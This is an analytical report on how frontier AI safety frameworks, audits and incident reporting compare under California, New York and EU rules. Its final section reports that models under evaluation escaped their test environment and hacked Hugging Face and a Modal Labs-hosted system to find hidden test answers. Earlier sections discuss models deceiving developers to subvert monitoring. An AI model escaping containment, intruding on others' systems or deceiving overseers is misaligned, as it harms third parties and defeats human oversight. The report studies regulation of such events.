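The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. It also lists the audit's methods, personnel and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to post a summary and a redacted version on its website, and it must send the redacted version to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first published reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

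The act entitles the agency and the Attorney General to see only the redacted audit report. But another clause protects unredacted reports "in the possession of" either office from public-records requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to obtain some.

Cooley (2026) compares the audit with those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and sees a shift from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to show that the processes work. That description fits if "work" means that the company does what it has written down. METR points out that the statute does not direct the auditor to assess whether a model is safe.

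An auditor could confirm that the company with the 60% threshold had published the new threshold and its reasons, run the promised test, recorded a score of 50% and reported the result accurately. But if models actually become dangerous at 45%, the company would have released a dangerous model despite passing the audit, and readers who took the audit as a safety certificate would be misled.

An audit can still uncover things that outsiders would otherwise not see. If a team had switched on a model three days before the promised tests were finished, an auditor might find evidence of it in the access logs. An auditor can also compare a redacted threshold with the actual test results, which Californian officials cannot do. Audits therefore partly answer the complaint that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, but they do not fix the problem of vague promises.

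It is less certain that there are enough good auditors. Representative Daniel Didech, quoted in Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, pointed to "small boutique firms" and large international accounting firms, and said legislators were comfortable keeping the requirement. Concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and others led to amendments clarifying auditors' qualifications and the audit's contents. Large accounting firms know how to test internal controls but probably have less experience with dangerous-capability tests, while small safety firms may know more about those tests and less about internal controls.

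The Illinois audit and the Code's outside evaluation can't replace each other, because evaluators test the model, while an auditor checks whether the company kept its promises. The evaluators' report would be useful evidence in the audit if the company had promised outside testing in its framework. A firm that did both would be auditing a process it had taken part in, and the Illinois audit report would have to disclose any resulting conflict of interest.

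### Can one system card serve every regime?

The system card that a company can use as its transparency report in both states could also supply large parts of its Model Report.

| Part of the card | States | The Code | Can one text serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details, release date, languages, outputs | Required | Not specifically required | Yes, written for the states |
| Uses and restrictions | Intended uses and general restrictions | Past and expected use, including in AI development | Partly; the AI Office needs more |
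| Design and intended behaviour | Not required | Architecture, training, principles, system prompt | No, unless the card goes beyond state law |
| Risk tests and results | Summaries | Full relevant results, methods and samples | Same analysis, two levels of detail |
| Reasons for release | Not required | Detailed justification with safety margins | No, unless the card goes beyond state law |
| Outside evaluation | Extent of involvement | Reports, access given and choice of evaluator | Partly |
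| Safeguards and security | Steps taken under the framework | All measures, and how they meet the Code | Partly; security details are best kept private |
| Plans for the next six months | Not required | Required | No |

A card that contains only what the states require leaves out much of what a Model Report must include. A company could publish the full report, since the Code lets it give the AI Office access through a public link, but it won't want to publish its security measures or development plans. The obvious solution is a public card with a confidential annex. This is easier because the Code lets a signatory refer to information it has already given the AI Office instead of repeating it.

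It is easier to start with a full Model Report, which contains most of what the states' four summaries need. The company can shorten it, add the basic facts and publish the result. It must also check that its assessment covers the risks on the states' list that the Code does not name, such as unsupervised theft or extortion by a model. The published card should then also serve as the public summary under the Code, if one is necessary, provided that it describes the safeguards at a high level. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, also starts with the EU requirements, drawing mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53.

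Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois also requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format, to help others verify claims about the model. The act does not define "machine-readable". An ordinary web page would probably qualify, but a company can avoid the question by posting a structured data file beside the card. Unlike the framework and audit duties, this one has no 2028 start date, so it would apply to the March 2027 release.

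Keeping a public card and a private annex also creates a legal risk, because the states' ban on misleading statements extends beyond documents filed with them. Suppose a company told the AI Office in the annex that a score of 50% left only a thin margin, but said in the public card that the model posed "no meaningful biological risk". If a state Attorney General obtained the annex in a lawsuit, it would be strong evidence that the card was misleading. A company would do better to write the full report first, draw the card from it, and have the same people approve both.

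## Whether one set of documents satisfies every regime

In May 2026 OpenAI published a single text that serves as both its safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the Code. Anthropic also has a compliance document, while Google has kept to one framework for all purposes. These choices affect how much text a developer can reuse and which of its promises a regulator can enforce.

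### Who signed the Code

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed all three chapters, according to the European Commission. They include six large American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM), France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The other 13 are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

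Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), published the day before the duties began, reported about four more signatories than the later list, even counting xAI in the latter. Some companies may have withdrawn in the meantime.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes its complaint that other parts of the EU's rules were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". Its safety framework still has to meet the same standard as Google's or OpenAI's.

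Meta did not sign the EU code of practice, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta's refusal to sign does not affect its obligations in California or New York.

Signing the Code also has a drawback. In April 2026 Anthropic was discussing its cybersecurity models with the Commission, although it did not yet offer them in the EU. *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said the company's commitment to the Code included a duty to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". Anthropic would now find it harder to argue that EU duties don't reach a model it keeps off the EU market,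 but Meta could still make that argument.

### One document or two

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called it the first such plan from a major AI company. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) said the framework would serve SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the company's older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

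The December announcement listed the risks covered as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By July 2026 Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to its description. Only the Code requires developers to assess that risk, so Anthropic is probably using the same document for the EU.

OpenAI has made a similar split. OpenAI (2026) calls its voluntary Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and presents its new *Frontier Governance Framework* as an application of that policy to specific legal duties. The *Frontier Governance Framework* names SB 53, the AI Act and the Code, but not New York's RAISE Act. Since the EU version is only a summary, OpenAI has three documents: the voluntary policy, the public compliance text and the full framework for the AI Office.

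Companies have sensible reasons to keep a voluntary policy separate. OpenAI points out that its policy may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on compute thresholds, so it can cover a dangerous model that the state laws miss. But keeping the policy separate also leaves its voluntary promises out of the document that California enforces.

The first version of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a substantially different version. If the policy had been Anthropic's framework under California's SB 53, the company would have had to publish a justification within 30 days. Anthropic gave its reasons, though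 no statute required it to. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to what a company writes in a voluntary policy.

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google has not adopted separate documents. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, tentatively welcomes this and argues that the other two companies did not need them. The overview, scope and governance sections of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mention no law by name, so a reader has to work out from the wording which duties Google had in mind.

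Meta has also revised its policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, and renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. CalcSnippets, a small technology site, dates the announcement of the new version to 8 April 2026. Meta now undertakes to review the framework at least annually and update it "as appropriate", which is very close to the wording of SB 53. In the first version, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reached the critical threshold and could not be made safe. The matching sentence in the new version commits Meta only to the measures in an accompanying table, so the strength of the promise depends on that table.

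METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists one policy for each of the other two companies. Microsoft's policy has the same title as OpenAI's compliance document.

| Developer | Public safety framework | Separate voluntary policy | Date of version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten February 2026 | December 2025; description broadened by July 2026 |
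| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework | 28 May 2026 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | None | 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, second version | None listed by METR | April 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | None listed by METR | 20 August 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | None listed by METR | 2025 |

### Two frameworks against the requirements

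OpenAI's and Google's documents are useful to compare because both companies signed the Code and must comply with SB 53, but only OpenAI wrote its text expressly for the two regimes.

| Subject | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control; none for manipulation | Capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI research and misalignment |
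| Decision to deploy | No deployment while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels | Deployment only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk |
| Outside evaluators | "May" take part | "May" take part, where appropriate |
| Model weights | A list of controls; covers insiders, but defines no class of outside attacker | A security level aimed at insiders and non-state attackers |
| Governance | Names the responsible companies and boards; leaves details to the Preparedness Framework | One paragraph, naming no one |
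| Internal use | Covered "in some cases"; no section of its own | Reviews of high-risk internal uses at certain capability levels |
| Incidents | A section on detection, response and reporting | Brief mentions under monitoring; no section of its own |
| Updates | Yearly assessment; changes and reasons published within 30 days | Yearly review, or earlier if adequacy is in doubt; a list of changes |

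OpenAI combined the two sets of rules mainly by using the Code's four risks as headings and placing the states' harms under them. For example, the state laws cover a model acting alone in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, and OpenAI includes this in its definition of loss of control. This is roughly the method we would expect, given how the legal definitions differ.

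The combined documents leave a small gap. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes "greater than 50 fatalities", while the state laws also count serious injuries. An attack that killed 40 people and seriously injured 200 would exceed the legal threshold but not OpenAI's. The gap is more likely loose drafting than a deliberate exclusion, because OpenAI puts "including" before its number and says elsewhere that it manages catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. It could easily fix the wording.

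The gap on manipulation is larger. The Code requires measurable tiers for each of its four risks, but OpenAI publishes none for manipulation and describes its approach as "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, which may well be true for influence campaigns because they depend on what many users do over time. The full framework may contain more than the public summary, though a company with a developed method would be unlikely to call it exploratory.

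Neither company's framework commits it to using outside evaluators for every new model. This satisfies California law, but the Code will normally require outside evaluators even where the public frameworks leave them optional.

New York's requirements would be harder to satisfy with these texts. OpenAI covers internal use mostly in passing, and says its processes apply internally "in some cases" without specifying which. Google is clearer, requiring a review before staff use a sufficiently capable model for high-risk work, such as automating AI research. On governance, however, Google says only that it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization". The GovAI commentary criticizes Google for not saying who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. From 1 January 2027 the New York Attorney General could ask the same questions, since the RAISE Act requires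 a description of governance "in detail".

Google's changes in April suggest that the Code has had some influence. The previous version recommended a lower security level for models with dangerous capabilities. The new one adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, which matches the Code's minimum. Both companies also use the awkward phrase "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which they probably took from the Code's security appendix. However, Google's new version still allows weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

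### How a European rule becomes enforceable in California

Using one text for two regimes can change what each regime is able to enforce. The Code, unlike SB 53, forbids developers to release a model whose risks they consider unacceptable. OpenAI included that rule in its designated Californian framework, which states that if the remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" without further safeguards. If OpenAI released a model whose risks its safety staff had found unacceptable, it would be breaking its own framework, and California could presumably fine it for doing so.

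OpenAI avoided this effect elsewhere. It limits its promise to update a Model Report to models "subject to the EU AI Act", and promises a plan to correct departures from the framework only "for the EU Code of Practice". The deployment rule has no such limit, as a lawyer reading the text for California would notice.

In practice the rule would be hard to enforce, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable, using "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Attorney General would need something like an internal company memo concluding that the risk was too high. Still, a developer that publishes a single text has to expect each regulator to read all of it, including the parts written for other regulators. This gives companies a reason to keep the shared text general and put the specific commitments in the confidential EU version, where Californians can't read them.

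Different legal entities can be responsible for the same document under different regimes. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with SB 53, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

### What the scored assessments found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of company frameworks. It scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, using the versions of their frameworks that existed in 2025. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It published a score, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion.

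Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best result on every criterion, was 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
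| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The gap is widest in governance, even though governance should need the least new research, since banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The highest score in analysis and evaluation was lower than in any other area, perhaps because there are no good methods to copy yet.

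Nearly all the companies shared several weaknesses. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, because they relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Safeguards against loss of control were mostly research plans. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

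Comparisons between companies, and between each company and the peer ceiling, are more informative than the total scores. SaferAI staff helped design the benchmark as well as apply it, the scoring involves judgment, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it met 34% of its legal duties.

The scores also predate the compliance documents that Anthropic and OpenAI now use, but the 2026 texts still have some of the same weaknesses. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, and Google separates "significant" from "severe" harm from weapons without explaining the boundary between them. Companies have made more progress on tracking changes. Stelling and colleagues complained that without change logs and reasons, outsiders could not tell whether a company was adapting its policy or weakening it. OpenAI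 now promises both, as SB 53 and the Code require. Google lists what it changed in April but gives few reasons in that list.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) offers a comparison more closely tied to the law. It compares the Code's rules on decisions and responsibilities with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and its companion, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, does the same for risk thresholds. Like SaferAI's scores, these comparisons use 2025 versions. They help readers see where a company's text falls short of the Code, but the public text is only part of what the AI Office receives.

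### Same headings, different safety

Laws and company policies increasingly have the same form. CSIS found that four measures for frontier developers recur in American and international rules, and that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice. If statutes require roughly the document that companies already publish, one document can serve several of them.

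All 12 companies in SaferAI's study had such a document, but their scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Having one is therefore little guide to how demanding a company's commitments are. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons applies when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, while Google's main threshold depends on whether the harm would be "severe". A model that helped a novice prepare a poison for a small attack might meet OpenAI's threshold but only Google's lower one, which calls for lighter precautions. Both companies could still file their documents under the same heading in California and the EU.

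The same framework works well for both California and the public side of the EU regime, provided that the developer starts from the Code. It would probably need more detail for New York, and the AI Office needs a fuller version in any case. Reuse mostly saves drafting, since the developer still has to do the testing, hire the evaluators and secure the weights to whichever standard is strictest.

There is much less evidence about what companies do than about what they write. A company may do more or less than it has promised, and Stelling and colleagues scored only the promises. Public complaints provide a little more evidence of conduct. In *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the campaign group PauseAI accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledges when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. No regulator could rule on that accusation. A campaigner with a similar complaint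 about a company's Californian framework in 2026 could take it to the Attorney General, but would first have to identify a promise specific enough to show that the company had broken it.

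## What counts as an incident and when it must be reported

A developer writes its own safety framework, but the law defines what counts as an incident, and the definition differs between regimes. For example, if someone steals a frontier model's weights but harms nobody with them, a signatory of the Code must report the theft to the AI Office within five days, while California and New York don't require a report.

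### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts four events as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them, that "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury";
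- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) has the same list in the same words.

The clauses on model weights and on loss of control apply only if someone is killed or injured. "Bodily injury" has no minimum severity, so a broken finger is enough. Neither statute defines "loss of control".

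The clause on catastrophic risk doesn't mention injury, because damage of more than $1 billion can also qualify. The harm probably has to reach the size in the definition, although the clause doesn't repeat the numbers. One could argue from that omission that any harm from a listed cause counts, however small. But then a model that evaded its developer's control and wrecked one car would be reportable as a catastrophic risk, and the injury condition in the loss-of-control clause would have almost no effect.

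Only the deception clause requires no harm. It excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a developer builds a test that tries to get a model to switch off its monitoring and lie about it, and the model does so, the developer does not have to report it. Without this exception, developers would have a reason not to run such tests.

The exception covers only tests designed to bring out deception, so it does not apply to a model that conceals what it did during an ordinary coding test. This distinction became a practical matter in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation, as Narayan (2026) recounts in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. The clause also applies only when a model deceives its own developer, so it does not cover lying to a customer or to another company's security team.

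### The EU's serious incident

The AI Act's definition, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance on high-risk systems, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
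- serious harm to property or the environment.

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the guidance does not address general-purpose models, so their developers must decide for themselves how broadly to read "indirectly". The duty covers more than customers' use of a model, since ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115* refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use".

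The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which aren't on the Act's list. These include cyberattacks and the copying of weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself. The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives the Act's definitions priority in any conflict, so a signatory could try to argue that a theft of weights that caused no harm isn't a serious incident. The argument is weak, because the Code sets a deadline for reporting such thefts. Meta could make it more easily because it didn't sign the Code.

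| Event | California and New York | EU, for signatories of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights and harm nobody | Not reportable | Reportable |
| A model deceives its developer but does no harm | Reportable, if catastrophic risk has materially increased and the test exception doesn't apply | Not by itself |
| One person dies after following a model's advice on a drug dose | Not reportable | Reportable |
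| Loss of control slightly injures one person | Reportable | Not by itself; harm to health must be serious |
| An agency uses a model to reject benefit claims from one ethnic group | Not reportable | Reportable |

The EU's definition of an incident is broader overall, but it does not cover everything in the states' definition. A company that checked events only against the EU list would miss deceptive behavior by a model, the only event on the states' list that gives officials a warning before anyone is harmed.

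The Code uses the term "near miss" for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories don't have to report each one, but when they report an actual incident, they include any patterns of near misses that seem connected to it.

### When each clock starts

CounselStack, a legal database, reproduces California's reporting section. The corresponding New York text is the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm involved.

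| Regime | Event | Deadline | Clock starts when the developer | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovers the incident | OES |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determines that one has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief | DIGIT |
| Both states | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovers that risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
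| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| The Code | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same | Same |

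When a reporting deadline starts running can matter as much as how long it is. City & State (2025) reported that California requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened. A company that spends three weeks confirming a suspected incident could therefore report it in the fifth week and still be on time, although a court might decide that the company had "discovered" it earlier.

New York closes that gap, though the drafting is slightly clumsy. Developers have 72 hours to report, counted from when they determine that an incident has occurred "or" from when they reasonably believe that one has. A lawyer could argue that this lets the developer pick the later date, but the legislators clearly meant the earlier one. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers must report whenever they reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

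Under the Code, the deadline also starts when a developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model played a part in the harm. A developer that reads about a power cut on Monday but first suspects its model on Thursday has until Saturday to report it. The Code relaxes its deadlines in "exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define. For developers that haven't signed the Code, the only time limit is the Act's "without undue delay".

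Companies can report only the incidents they find, so the Code requires signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report problems. California and New York let companies decide how to look for incidents, but they also accept reports from the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where anybody can file a report confidentially.

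The 24-hour duty applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses the danger, so in most cases somebody must already have been hurt. The company must disclose the incident to an appropriate authority "as required by law", which could mean that the duty exists only if another law requires the disclosure. A careful company wouldn't rely on that reading with lives at stake. It also shouldn't assume that calling the police replaces the report to OES or DIGIT.

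### What a report contains and who may read it

The states require a report to include only the event's date, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to.

Under the Code, the initial report has seven items:

1. the start and end dates;
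2. the harm and its victims;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model involved;
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement;
6. the company's response;
7. anything it recommends that the authorities do.

The company provides all this information to the best of its knowledge and records what it doesn't yet know. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report, due within 60 days of resolution, covers the seven items again and adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns found through monitoring. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that led to those outputs and any safeguards that failed. Signatories keep the records for at least five years.

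The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission has said reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm has slight doubts about whether this will hold in practice. The reporting sections of the California and New York laws don't include the same assurance, though New York lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026).

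California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so the public can't obtain them through records requests. California still allows the Attorney General or OES to send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after they "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. New York's DIGIT may send reports to other government bodies and "may consider" the same risks, but doesn't have to. In the EU, the AI Act's general confidentiality rules protect what developers submit under Article 55.

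The public gets a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Johnson (2025), a reporter for CalMatters, observed that Californians therefore won't learn which models were involved. Because there are so few frontier developers, even an anonymous description might be easy to trace, so officials have a reason to keep it vague.

### Stolen weights and a hospital

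The company from the earlier examples has signed the Code and has sold its model in America and Europe since 22 March 2027. In June, criminals use a stolen copy of the model to attack a hospital in Antwerp. All three regimes apply, because neither state's definition limits where the injury can happen. The times below are in California time, and each of the Code's days is counted as 24 hours, which is the safest reading.

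At 9 a.m. on Monday, 7 June, the company's security team confirms that an intruder copied the weights over the weekend. The company now has five days to report the theft under the Code. No reporting deadline starts in California or New York, because the theft has injured nobody. Even if the thieves emailed that evening to say they would attack a hospital, the 24-hour duty probably wouldn't apply, because there would still be no critical safety incident.

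At 2 p.m. on Wednesday, news sites report that an attack has shut down the hospital's records and patient monitors. Several patients are injured, one seriously. Nothing connects the attack with the stolen model yet, so no new reporting deadline starts.

At 8 p.m. that day, Belgian investigators send the company a piece of the attackers' software. It contains a file name that existed only on the server the intruder had copied. The company now has good reason to suspect its model, which starts New York's 72-hour reporting period and the Code's two-day period for critical infrastructure. Because the attackers are still inside the hospital's systems and other patients are in danger, the company should also assume it has 24 hours to warn the police.

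At 10 a.m. on Friday, forensic tests confirm that the attackers ran the stolen weights. California's 15 days start now at the latest.

| Filing | Recipient | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of imminent danger | Police or a public safety agency | Thursday 10 June, 8 p.m. | Not prescribed; what the attackers have and who is at risk |
| Initial report on the hospital | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | Friday 11 June, 8 p.m. | The Code's seven items |
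| Initial report on the theft | Same | Saturday 12 June, 9 a.m. | The same seven items |
| Critical safety incident report | DIGIT | Saturday 12 June, 8 p.m. | The states' four items |
| Critical safety incident report | OES | Saturday 26 June, 10 a.m. | The states' four items |
| Interim report | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | Four weeks after the initial report | Updates and new findings |
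| Final report | Same | 60 days after resolution | All nine items |

The company could cover the theft and the attack in one European report by Friday evening, since they belong to the same chain of events. The states would need only a few sentences: an intruder copied the weights, criminals used them against a hospital on 9 June, patients were injured, and internal use of the model was not involved. The AI Office would also want to know how the intruder got in, what links the software to the model, and whether it should warn other hospitals.

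Lawyers could contest two of these deadlines. The company might deny that the theft "results in" injury, since the criminals chose to attack. But stolen weights can injure people only when someone uses them, so the clause would hardly ever apply under that reading. The company has a better case against the Code's two-day deadline. If the hospital reopens within a week, the disruption is serious but perhaps not irreversible, and the five-day deadline for cyberattacks would apply instead. Nobody can know on Wednesday night how long the hospital will stay shut, so it is safer to file within two days.

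The stolen model might have been fine-tuned by then, so the company may not know how it behaves. In her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces, Governor Hochul anticipated that a report on a model modified by an outsider could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. New York's enacted reporting section does not include this language, but the company can still say in its short and plain statement that it does not know.

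If the company filed in Brussels on Friday, 11 June, its first interim report would be due by 9 July. If one of the patients died on 20 June, the company couldn't safely wait until 9 July to report the death, because deaths have their own ten-day deadline.

If the company regards the matter as resolved on 30 July, the final report is due by 28 September. The incident can count as resolved even if the criminals still have the weights, because the Code requires only that the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the remaining risks.

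### The same attack with nobody hurt

Now change one fact. The hospital's systems fail in the same way, but nurses move every patient in time and nobody suffers an injury.

If no one had been injured, the developer would not have to report to DIGIT or OES. Nor would it have a 24-hour duty to warn an authority, even if the attackers were still in the network and patients were still in danger. The states' clauses on weights and loss of control both require an injury, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The developer would still have to report the theft and the disruption to the AI Office, with interim and final reports to follow, but would no longer have to report harm to health.

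This is hard to reconcile with SB 53's own findings, in which the legislature declared that prompt reports should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". A stolen frontier model is surely an emerging risk, yet the statute requires the theft to be reported to the state only after someone has been hurt as a result.

Some limit on reporting can reasonably be defended, because "unauthorized access" could include an engineer opening the wrong folder, and OES would learn nothing from such reports. But a limit based on seriousness, like the one in the Code, would exclude those cases and still cover the theft of model weights. In New York, DIGIT could try to require reports of stolen weights under its rule-making power in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), although a developer could object that the legislature deliberately left out harmless thefts.

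### One clock and one form

The Code's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure incidents is shorter than New York's 72 hours, which is often thought to be the strictest, so a company that used 72 hours for everything would miss it. To meet every deadline, a company could start a single clock at the first reasonable suspicion of any event on either list, warn the authorities within 24 hours if anyone is in danger, and send the initial reports within 48 hours.

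Early reports tend to be less accurate because, two days into a break-in, investigators often don't know what the intruder took, and the people who could write the report are busy containing the damage. California's 15-day deadline gives companies time to write a better first account. Still, an early report doesn't have to be wrong. The four items the states require take an hour to write, both states accept amendments, and the Code lets a company record what it doesn't know.

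A company should use one reporting clock for every regime, but it should check an incident against each regime's definition before filing rather than send every report to every regulator. California and New York exempt reports "of a critical safety incident" from their public records laws. If the company voluntarily told OES about a harmless theft, a journalist could argue that the exemption didn't apply, and the description of its security failure might become public.

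A single form would need these fields:

| Field | Why the form needs it |
|---|---|
| Initial, interim, amended or final | The Code requires successive reports; the states allow amendments |
| Time of first suspicion, and of confirmation | Shows whether the company met each deadline |
| Dates and a plain description | Every regime requires them |
| Why the event qualifies, answered for each regime | The states require reasons, and the definitions differ |
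| Connection with internal use | The states require it |
| Harm, victims, chain of events, model, evidence, response and recommendations | The Code's initial report |
| Root cause and related patterns | The Code's final report |
| What the company does not yet know | The Code requires it |

The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has a useful field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, and another for the date on which the company realised it had to report. act legal expected the Commission's template for general-purpose models to have the first field too, and implies that it doesn't.

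A company could send all three regulators the same single page, with the items the states require and the plain description, and add an annex with the European details for the AI Office. The annex would contain the root cause analysis, which a company has good reason not to share with more regulators than it must. For now each regulator runs its own channel, and nothing obliges OES or DIGIT to accept a shared page. The OECD's framework for reporting AI incidents might give the regulators a neutral starting point, since the Commission's draft guidance already aims to align the EU's incident monitoring with it "wherever possible".

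## How the rules handled the AI break-ins of summer 2026

The reporting rules had their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into another company's systems. The break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI did not have to report it in California. The company notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required it to.

### The incidents

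Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it (Fortune, 2026). Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

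OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of two models in a closed environment. The models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the hidden answers to the test, as The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) explains. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, and the law firm Faegre Drinker describes the other as more powerful and unreleased. TechTimes' *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reported that the attack also reached a customer's system hosted by a second company, Modal Labs.

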